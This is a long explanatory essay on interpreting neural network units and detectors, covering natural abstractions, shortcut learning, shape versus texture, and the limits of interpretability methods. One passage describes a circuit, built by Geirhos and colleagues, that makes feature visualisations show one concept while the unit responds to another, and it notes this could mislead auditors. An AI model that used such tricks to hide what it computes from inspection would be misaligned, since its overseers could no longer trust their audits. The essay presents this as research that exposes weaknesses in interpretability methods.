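Countless rules fit any set of training pictures. One rule for trees might be "has a trunk and branches, unless the photograph was taken on the third of May", which fits if no training picture of a tree was taken that day. Nobody expects a network to learn that rule, because training favours some rules over others that fit equally well. This preference is called inductive bias, and people disagree about whether it leads to categories like ours.

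In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that a detector's category often matches ours. He reasoned that the exact positions of a tree's molecules have almost no influence on anything far away, because random motion in the air swamps their effects. Only a much shorter summary still matters at a distance, such as the tree's presence and size. A predictor with limited capacity cannot track every molecule, so it has to use summaries. If the same summary helps predict many distant things, many different predictors may learn it.

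A LessWrong post, *the natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*, divides this view into three claims: the world allows short summaries of what matters at a distance, humans use these summaries in everyday thought and language, and many other kinds of learners will arrive at them too. Treating a detector's category as ours requires all three. If the second claim fails for some category, networks might agree with each other about it and still differ from us.

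The argument is stronger for some learners than for others. A learner that follows a wood through the year has good reason to group bare trees with leafy ones, since a bare tree in January predicts a leafy tree in June, but a learner given unconnected summer photographs has much less reason to. Wentworth's rough check for a natural category is whether people can learn it from a few examples. After seeing five pictures of trees, for instance, they can usually find the trees among five new pictures. They would probably recognise a bare tree even if the first five were all in leaf, but they would be drawing on their experience of winter as well as the pictures.

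### Natural latents

Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on conditions under which two learners must arrive at the same summary. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as photographs of the same wood from its north and south sides. Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent as a summary that meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the summary, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
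- **Redundancy:** we can work out the summary from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The statement "This is an oak wood" comes fairly close. You can tell this from either photograph alone, and it explains much of what the two have in common.

Now suppose that two learners assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. The first has a summary L that satisfies mediation, and the second has a summary M that satisfies redundancy. We can compute M from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same value. Once we fix L, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed values of M are independent as well. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. L therefore determines M. If each summary satisfies both conditions, each determines the other, and the learners have the same category under different names. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which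 the conditions hold only approximately.

This answers the argument that data leave the rule open, because the proof does not depend on how either learner is built. However, its conditions are demanding. Redundancy fails for "there are trees here" if a wall hides the trees in just one photograph. The learners must also make the same predictions, and the conclusion covers only what those predictions treat as possible. If both learners assign zero probability to leafless trees, the proof treats "has a trunk and branches" and "is green" as the same summary, so it cannot be used to predict what either learner would do with a leafless tree. The density-ratio bound fails in the same case. A learner with a rich model of the world that includes winter would avoid this problem, but the proof does not establish that a given network has such a model.

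### How much comes from the world and how much from the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, partly objected in a comment on *Alignment By Default*. He agreed that human brains and image classifiers both seem to have a category for trees, and that neither seems to have one for "head or thumb but not any other body part". But he called such patterns "a joint property of the world and an inductive bias". The biases he meant are that patterns tend to recur, tend to be localised in space and time, and often consist of smaller patterns close together. These biases help explain why neither seems to have the head-or-thumb category, but they do much less to rule out a category for greenness, since green patches also recur and occupy connected regions of a picture.

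*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes shared categories almost entirely to similarities between the systems. The two positions lead to different predictions about a network unlike us. If this one is right, a network's agreement with us about trees is evidence that it resembles us in some relevant way, and we should expect less agreement as its design and training data differ more from ours.

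There is plenty of evidence that separately trained networks converge, but it does not settle why. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes. Training followed a very similar course in most runs, though a few were outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale internal structure of four small models that differed only in their seed, although the researchers examined only one closely. The models in each study shared a training procedure, so they may have converged because the world favours certain categories or because they were so alike. Researchers would have to compare networks with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, to separate these explanations.

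Convergence is also uneven. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models with different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave to the next word. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words with more content. This fits the results on unfamiliar inputs, because models trained separately agree best where the data are plentiful.

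### The pull of simple features

When several features fit the training data about equally well, networks tend to rely on the simplest. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Greenness is simple for an image classifier, because one filter in the first layer can detect it from the colour of a few pixels. Recognising branches takes several layers, because the network has to find edges, join them into lines and detect how the lines meet.

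A small calculation shows how this can decide between the two tree rules. Let a detector's score be

u × greenness + v × branching,

and let it answer "tree" when the score is positive. Greenness is +3 for a green picture and −3 for any other. Branching is +1 if branches are present and −1 if they are not. The larger numbers for greenness represent a signal that is easier to pick up. Both weights start at zero, and training adjusts them in small steps that reduce the logistic loss, a standard penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. As before, 1% of the training images show leafless trees.

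At first u grows almost three times as fast as v. A leafless tree scores v − 3u, which is negative, so the detector rejects it. The other 99% of images affect the weights less as the detector becomes more confident about them. By the time u stops growing, v is growing at only about one twenty-fifth of its original speed, and the detector still rejects every leafless tree. With much more training, v becomes large enough for the detector to accept leafless trees, because only branching fits all the images. But if the training data contain no leafless trees, u stays exactly three times v, and the detector never accepts one, however long it trains.

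A real network can also fit the exceptions one at a time. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports evidence that this happens. By the end of training, the loss no longer differed between examples that matched a spurious cue and examples that did not. But when Kumar applied the same disturbance to every input, the network's answer changed far more often on the examples that did not match. Kumar's explanation is that one shared rule handles the examples that match the cue, while the others depend on more fragile fits to individual inputs. A tree detector that worked this way could be right about every leafless tree in its training set and wrong about most new ones.

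Kumar then used these fragile examples to rebalance the training data. On Waterbirds, a standard test in which a bird's type usually matches its background, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Accuracy reached 85.8% with labels that identified the groups directly. Other training choices also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* links larger training steps with less dependence on spurious cues.

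A preference for simple rules can also favour our category. If the training pictures include many bare trees, trees in snow and red trees in autumn, a rule based on colour needs a long list of exceptions, and "has a trunk and branches" may be the simplest rule that fits. Whether the preference favours greenness or a trunk and branches therefore depends on how often the training pictures show one without the other.

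### Containing a category and using it

In the calculation above, the detector had access to a branching signal that perfectly separated trees from everything else, but training still put most of the weight on greenness. So a detector can respond mainly to greenness even when the network it draws on contains our category, as Hobson suspected of the tree unit. The natural abstraction argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the network contains the category.

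In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth estimated separately how likely a system is to contain a category and how likely it is to use it. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training on data about what people want would produce a system that acts on those values. Such data are always an imperfect stand-in for the values. He hoped they might be good enough to direct the system to the right category, yet too noisy for it to learn the quirks of how people had collected them. He added that there might be no data that meet both conditions.

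The same thing can happen with trees. Suppose the people labelling the training photographs work quickly and overlook most bare trees. Even if the network has an excellent category for trees, a detector that used it would agree with the labels less often than one that responded only to trees in leaf. This is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, so retraining with a different random seed would not fix it. Training on more photographs labelled the same way would only make the detector match the labellers' mistakes more closely.

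## Which unrelated cues do image classifiers come to depend on?

The greenness detector was invented, but researchers have measured similar failures in real image classifiers. In these cases, the detector is a whole network or one of its outputs, and people infer what it detects from the training labels. They expect an output trained on pictures labelled "cow" to respond to cows.

### How a shortcut forms

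A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious cue instead of the feature its makers intended. Suppose 995 of 1,000 training pictures of cows show them on grass, the other five show them on beaches, and grass is uncommon in pictures of other things. A network can detect grass, like greenness in the tree example, more easily than an outline.

Under the logistic loss, each picture of a cow pulls on the weights in proportion to how far the classifier's probability for "cow" falls short of 100%. If every picture starts at 50%, the 1,000 pictures pull towards the outline with a total strength of 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. They pull about as strongly towards grass, which the classifier learns first. Once grass alone raises the probability of "cow" to 98%, the 995 pictures with grass pull with a strength of only 995 × 0.02, or about 20. The five beach pictures, which the classifier now gives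 a 2% chance of showing a cow, add 5 × 0.98, or about 5. The pull towards the outline has fallen from 500 to about 25, although the classifier has learned very little about outlines.

A classifier that relies on pasture to identify cows will tend to miss cows on beaches and report cows in empty pastures until further training teaches it the outline of a cow.

### Cows, camera traps and swapped backgrounds

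Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) illustrated the first error in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by giving three photographs to a commercial tagging service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another picture of cows by the sea, the top five included "mammal" but not "cow". People often cite this example, but three photographs are too few to show how common the error is.

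Beery and colleagues also measured the effect of new surroundings, using pictures from biologists' automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on 13,553 pictures from ten places to recognise 15 kinds of animal. It was wrong on 19% of new pictures from those places and on 41% of pictures from nine other places. Each place had its own mix of species, so a particular rock or bush could be a useful clue to the animal in front of it, but only at that place. When the researchers cropped the pictures closely around the animals, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new places was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting and camera position also differed between places, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to the background.

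In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The backgrounds came from other photographs of the same class in one set of pictures and from photographs of a random class in the other. Both sets contained the flaws that cutting and pasting produces, so those flaws can't explain a difference between them. Networks trained on all of ImageNet scored 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones, and networks trained only on the nine classes scored 13 to 22 points lower.

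Some backgrounds had much larger effects than these averages. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. One background taken from a picture of an insect made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. When they removed the object and filled the gap with pieces of background, networks trained on the nine classes still gave the missing object's class 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on all of ImageNet did so only 12% to 21% of the time.

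More accurate networks in that study tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, but Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) found in *How Far Is Too Far?* that the problem persists. They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet categories onto 1,137 backgrounds and tested 35 models. These included CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures and can classify a picture by finding the category name that matches it best. Every model became less accurate as the pasted object became less similar to the one that had originally appeared against the background, with a drop of 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar pairs. The paper does not report on chat assistants that answer questions about pictures, which may behave differently.

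Predicting errors from this result requires knowing which pairs a network will treat as dissimilar. Bersch and colleagues measured similarity with the final layers of ten classifiers, where each category has its own list of weights, and counted two categories as similar if their lists pointed in nearly the same direction. When they instead used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, the curve had a different shape. They did not test whether their measure agrees with people's judgments of similarity, so someone who finds a picture strange can't assume that the network will do badly on it. With some backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the object became less similar. This happened more often with indoor scenes and other human surroundings than with nature scenes.

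One of the models, a vision transformer, divides the picture into small patches and combines information from them to reach an answer. It sometimes answered wrongly even though many patches indicated the right object. The right category was among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. Bersch and colleagues raised accuracy by 5.7 points by switching to the second-choice answer when the patches supported it, although they measured the gain on the pictures they had used to choose the switching rule. So a classifier can contain the evidence it needs and still fail to use it, as the invented tree detector did. However, most of the decline in accuracy came from pictures where few patches indicated the object.

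### Texture and shape

A shortcut can also be a property of the object itself. Elephants have wrinkled grey skin, so a classifier that responds only to the skin will recognise nearly every photograph of an elephant. But it will miss a smooth bronze statue of an elephant, and may label a close-up of a grey leather sofa as an elephant.

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one kind of object with the texture of a different kind. A network's shape bias is the fraction of images in which it names the shape, counting only those in which it names either the shape or the texture. People mostly went by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and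 colleagues, 2025) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, favoured the texture in 70–80% of trials. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks, the type ResNet-50 belongs to, recognise objects by texture.

Later work has found several faults in the test. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more texture than a real object would. Doshi and colleagues found that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training them on repainted pictures did. The score also ignores images where the network names neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks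 answer with any of their labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so they named neither in about three quarters. Some images are hard for people too. One shows a keyboard that is no longer recognisable after being repainted with elephant skin.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also object that the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. They replaced the conflict test with one that weakened one kind of evidence at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away fine detail left ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them, ResNet-50 kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

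These two figures for ResNet-50 aren't directly comparable, because the smoothing was much milder than the shuffling. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. But the shuffling result is strong evidence by itself, because shuffling hardly alters the texture within each square, and a network that relied mainly on texture should have classified the shuffled pictures well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts. A version of the same network trained with more modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures, so the weakness was largely due to training rather than to the network's design.

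Kim and colleagues built a cleaner test that shows shapes and textures in separate images, using 20 easily recognised kinds of object. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on a scale from 0 (responds only to shape) to 1 (responds only to texture), compared with 0.77 on the original images. The lower score doesn't necessarily contradict the original finding, because a network may recognise both cues equally well when they appear separately and still favour texture when they conflict. Three newer models, trained with captions as CLIP was, all favoured shape on the new test but showed no consistent preference on the old one.

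The interpretation "this network detects textures" summarised the network's behaviour on one unusual set of images, and it held up poorly when researchers changed the images. The interpretation "this unit detects trees" had much the same problem.

### A snorkel class that responds to water

Classifiers can also learn to rely on objects that often appear alongside the one they are meant to recognize. Researchers can look for such cues by varying a picture and watching how the classifier's score changes. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) automated this search for cases where users can see only the probabilities a classifier returns.

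The method starts with a vague description such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the description into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the chosen category, for example "snorkel". One language model suggests how to change the description, based on whether the probability is rising or falling and how far it is from the target. A second language model makes the change. The cycle repeats up to 1,000 times, stopping early if the classifier labels ten pictures in a row "snorkel". The system also keeps a list of single words that produce high-scoring pictures when used alone.

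In this search, water, waves and marine animals often triggered ResNet-50's "snorkel" output, even without a snorkel. The "daisy" output responded more to background vegetation than to the flower's form, and "baseball player" responded to features of outdoor sports in general. A vision transformer's "space bar" output responded to scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible.

These examples show a cue producing a response without the object, but Carnemolla and colleagues don't report how often this happens. They also found the examples in generated pictures, which may differ from photographs in ways that affect the classifier. With the settings they used for ordinary categories, a description counted as successful once the probability reached 1%, so a word on the final list may name something that raises the score without being enough to produce the answer. The search also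 doesn't show whether the classifier would miss a snorkel lying on a kitchen table. Because the search works through language, it can fail to find triggers that are hard to put into words. It did poorly on "howler monkey", where the training photographs often contain dense foliage with subtle patterns.

The evidence that the words identify real cues is better for Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which the type of bird usually matches the background. An ordinary classifier trained on it scores 97.3% on average but only 62.6% on its worst group. Starting from "a picture of a bird", the search produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used words like these to find training pictures where the bird and background probably didn't match, then trained a new classifier that gave more weight to the groups it did worst on. Accuracy on the worst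 group rose to 88.6%, while average accuracy fell to 91.0%.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known story about shortcuts is about a tank detector that may never have existed. In the version Neil Fraser published in 1998, the Pentagon wanted a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest. It classified every test photograph correctly, but did no better than chance on new photographs from the Pentagon. All the original photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

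The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of a story in which a neural network trained to detect tanks learned to detect the weather instead, and concludes that this "probably never happened". The versions differ on whether the tanks appeared in sun or cloud, and some replace the weather with the time of day or differences in how the film was developed. In others, the network was supposed to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

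The essay did find a real project, a system that Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford built in 1962–63 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The surviving accounts don't mention a failure like the one in the story, and preliminary studies for the project had already covered ways to remove differences in brightness. The essay suggests that the legend began at a conference in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question about work of this kind.

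It also corrects a similar story about a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. The classifier was real, but its makers trained it badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice the problem when shown an explanation of its answers.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman later reproduced the tank story with a real classifier. They fine-tuned a vision transformer from CLIP on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The classifier perfectly separated the 30 training pictures shown in the paper. They then had it rank unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks went together less closely. In a random sample of 30, most of the pictures at the "tank" end of the ranking had no tank. CLIP had already been trained on a great many captioned pictures and could presumably recognise tanks, but the fine-tuned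 classifier still relied on brightness.

### Choosing between two hypotheses

The training labels in this experiment fit at least two rules, "the picture shows a tank" and "the picture is bright". The experiments on underspecification showed that repeated training may produce different rules by chance. Leask and colleagues instead used an algorithm designed to find a second rule that also fits the labels. They call the general approach concept extrapolation because it concerns how to extend a concept beyond its training examples.

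The algorithm produces a classifier for each rule. The researchers then look for the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers disagree most. One might be a bright forest, which the original classifier calls a tank and the new one calls a forest. Another might be a tank in poor light, which the original calls a forest and the new one calls a tank. Someone who sees both pictures can tell that the original classifier relies on brightness and the new one detects tanks, and can choose the new one. In the pictures that Leask and colleagues display, the new classifier also separates the unlabelled tanks from the forests correctly.

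Asking a person to label pictures on which the two rules disagree is efficient, because one such label is enough to eliminate one of them. Labelling ordinary training pictures would not help, because both rules give the same answer on all of them. The person also doesn't have to guess beforehand that brightness might be the problem.

However, the method needs unlabelled pictures in which the two features do not always appear together. If every new tank also appeared in sunshine, the two classifiers could agree on all the new pictures, leaving no reason to prefer either. The right rule must also be among those the algorithm finds. Suppose all the training pictures of tanks also showed a muddy track, and the algorithm returned "bright" and "muddy track". A person shown a tank on a muddy track in poor light would choose the second rule and still have a faulty detector. A picture of an empty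 muddy track would reveal the mistake, but the two classifiers may agree on that picture because both follow cues.

It is also hard to judge how well the method works in general, because Leask and colleagues give no accuracy figures and don't say how many pictures they used. A reader who asked for technical details was referred to earlier essays on the idea and promised a paper with the specifics.

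### When context is legitimate evidence

Despite these results, a good classifier arguably should use the background, as people do. A brown blur in a pasture is more likely to be a cow than the same blur at sea, and a classifier that ignored this would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on their nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of the test pictures correctly. When they trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, its accuracy on mismatched pictures rose by 22 percentage points, but it did worse on the original photographs.

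Some of the apparent errors are also reasonable given the labels available. A classifier that must assign one of nine classes has no "none of these" option for a photo of empty seabed, so "fish" is the best label it can give. The same label would be a serious mistake in a system that biologists were using to count fish.

The reply works less well for objects in plain view. Suppose that only one beach photograph in about a thousand shows a cow, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against a cow before the shape in the picture is considered. If the shape is a blur that is ten times as likely to appear when a cow is present, the odds are still about 100 to 1 against, and the classifier should give "cow" a low probability. But if the picture shows horns, a muzzle and four hooves, the shape might be a million times as likely with a cow as without one, which would make the odds about 1,000 to 1 in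 favour. A classifier that misses this cow has given too much weight to the background or too little to the animal.

Depending on context is also an error when the association doesn't hold where people use the classifier. At a camera that photographs mostly bobcats, the rocks in view are good evidence of a bobcat, but similar rocks at another camera may not be. A classifier that depends on the rocks can therefore be reasonable for sorting next month's pictures from the old cameras but unsuitable for pictures from new cameras.

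No one can say in general which features are mere context. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Texture may well distinguish a field of wheat from a field of grass seen from above, so a classifier that responds to it may be using the same feature an expert would, even though its output is labelled only "wheat".

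## What do the usual ways of interpreting a unit leave out?

A unit in the middle of the network has no label, unlike a classifier's "wheat" output, so researchers have to infer what it detects from its behaviour. Each of the usual methods uses a different small sample of inputs. For example, the overlap scores for the tree units came from a generator's ordinary pictures and a fixed list of names. Other methods let a person or a language model describe the sample freely, but the description is still limited to what the sample contains.

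### The strongest responses

A common way to interpret a unit is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) automates this for the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a long list of features, only some of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning.

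Karmacharya and colleagues trained SAEs on a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. For each feature, they showed the language model GPT-5.5 a grid of the nine photographs that activated it most strongly and asked for one sentence on what the feature was looking for. The prompt included sample answers such as "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web". (Their description of the method mentions 25 photographs, but the prompt uses nine.)

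A grid of nine photographs shows a tiny part of what activates a feature. Each SAE had 2,048 features, and in the two earlier layers 128 of them were active for each input. The average feature was therefore active for one input in 16, or roughly 80,000 of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training photographs. A feature might activate at a strength of 9 for spiders on webs and 5 for chain-link fences. If the collection contains at least nine photographs of spiders on webs, the grid won't show any fences, and the label won't include them.

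The grid also leaves out every case where the feature fails to respond. If the feature doesn't respond to webs covered in frost, the grid won't show them, and nobody reading the label would expect the failure. Adding more of the strongest responses to the grid might eventually bring in the fences, but never the frosted webs.

### One neuron with three readings

The strongest responses also depend on which collection of sentences the researchers use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and found the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221.

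The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or bag. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear interpretation of the unit and several good examples to support it.

The same was true of neurons other than 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues took sentences from four collections, grouped them into sets of ten, and had two people look for a pattern in each set. Both people found one in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most strongly, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions had patterns in 82% of their sets, about as often as single neurons. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore little evidence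 that the network uses a neuron to detect anything in particular.

The explanation is partly geometrical. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences form clusters, and the ten furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a country may all be in one fishing village, so they have a lot in common besides their latitude. In another country, the ten northernmost houses may share something quite different. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a linear classifier could easily tell the four collections apart, so each collection occupies its own region.

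Some relationships between neurons and words held across collections. The researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. In any one collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in frequency, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four. The words that did so most often included "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that the neurons' stable triggers may be much more ordinary than song titles.

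### Pictures made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a particular collection of images because it creates an input from scratch. It usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to increase the unit's activation. If the result looks like feathers, researchers conclude that the unit detects feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that this conclusion can be completely wrong. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, an image classifier. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to donuts. A third unit, E, comes from a separate classifier and is 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial pictures that arise during visualisation. The circuit's output is

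A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is larger than any activation. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The procedure therefore draws a donut, but the unit responds to photographs of feathers and ignores photographs of donuts.

Geirhos and colleagues put such a circuit behind every output of the network, so that each output had the visualisation of a different category. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method used extra filters instead of a classifier that recognises the artificial pictures. Visualisations activate units far more strongly than photographs do, and these filters stay inactive below that level. With these filters, all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, had nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy did not change.

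Few networks are likely to contain a circuit like this, although a company trying to mislead an auditor could add one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They measured how similarly two images activate each layer, on a scale where photographs from the same category score 1 and photographs from different categories score 0. A category's visualisation and its photographs scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and higher only in the last third. So in most layers, an artificial picture of a cat and a photograph of a cat produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of a cat and a pizza.

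Low similarity in the earliest layers wouldn't matter much, since an artificial picture can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. But similarity was also low in layers that earlier researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. This means a picture can produce a strong "cat" output without the network going through the steps that normally lead to it. The check covered only the network's outputs, so it doesn't show how well visualisation works for units further inside.

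Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well we can predict a unit's activation from even a perfect visualisation. Suppose the procedure finds the exact pictures that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, 1 and 0. If we always guess 0.5 for a new picture, we are never wrong by more than 0.5, and no method that uses the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error for every neural network. This is because for any unit, there is another with the same two extremes that responds so differently to other pictures that no single prediction can be accurate for both.

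Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.9 for every ordinary photograph of a tree and another has 0.1. If both reach their maximum of 1 for the same strange picture of a tree and their minimum of 0 for the same grey square, their visualisations are identical. We couldn't tell from these visualisations whether a unit's activation for the next tree will be above or below the midpoint. Knowing that the unit belongs to a trained network doesn't guarantee that we can. Visualisations guarantee a correct prediction only for very simple functions, such as a straight line that depends on one number.

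This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that visualisations usually mislead. The same objection applies to the top examples from a dataset, because they too show only the inputs that activate a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways.

### Written explanations and their scores

Describing hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand would take too long, so in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. To score each explanation, they gave it to GPT-4 with some pieces of text, and GPT-4 estimated how active the neuron would be at each point. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

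The score sounds like a test of prediction, but it depends heavily on the choice of text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that it used only ten pieces, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" and nothing else, and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strong examples all contain "2000", so they fit. The error shows up only if a random piece contains "2001". If one piece in 1,000 does, the chance of finding at least one among the five is

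1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%.

So the explanation can get a perfect score in 99.5% of cases, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it mentions.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those phrases fitted the explanation.

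On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and half of the phrases that activated it did not fit the explanation. One neuron, which GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Any activation above zero counted as a response, so some of the unexplained activity may have been faint. Even so, the explanations did not predict it, and the sentences were ordinary English. The original score also had almost no correlation (−0.1) with Huang and colleagues' measure of how accurate the explanations were, although a correlation is hard to detect when every score lies between 0.8 and 1.

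In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, then replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the answer in this way.

One reason may be that a concept is spread over many neurons. When the researchers trained a linear probe on groups of 16 neurons with similar explanations, its accuracy at recognising the concept rose to 0.73. But a probe on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations helped only slightly.

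### Units with several unrelated triggers

Some units have no single correct interpretation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If cats produce stronger responses, the top examples may show only cats, and the label "cat face" will not predict the unit's response to cars.

A network can use such units without confusion when their triggers rarely occur together. Suppose one unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, and another to car fronts and bicycle wheels. The next layer can detect cats by subtracting the second activation from the first. If each trigger produces an activation of 1, a cat gives 1 − 0 = 1 and a car gives 1 − 1 = 0. A bicycle gives 0 − 1 = −1, which a typical unit would turn into 0. Two units can therefore help distinguish three kinds of object. This is an example of what researchers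 call superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap.

The arrangement can fail when familiar things appear in unfamiliar combinations. A cat beside a bicycle gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the next layer misses the cat. In this invented case, we could predict the mistake from a correct list of every unit's triggers, but not from the interpretation "this unit detects cat faces".

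Sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover the separate features from overlapping units. Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some units that nobody had managed to interpret contribute to interpretable features. This supports the idea that the units were the wrong thing to label, but the new features may still not reliably detect what their labels describe.

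### SAE features with missing cases

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that SAE features can fail to respond to cases that their labels plainly cover. The paper studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using SAEs released by Google DeepMind. One feature responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", although the model could name the word's first letter and a linear probe could detect that letter from the model's activations.

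Another feature, which responded to variants of the word "short", supplied the first letter instead. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to give the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. Chanin and colleagues then removed the part of this feature that pointed in the probe's "starts with S" direction and repeated the experiment. This time, switching the feature off had no significant effect, so the removed part had been supplying the letter. They call this "feature absorption" because the specific feature absorbs the general one.

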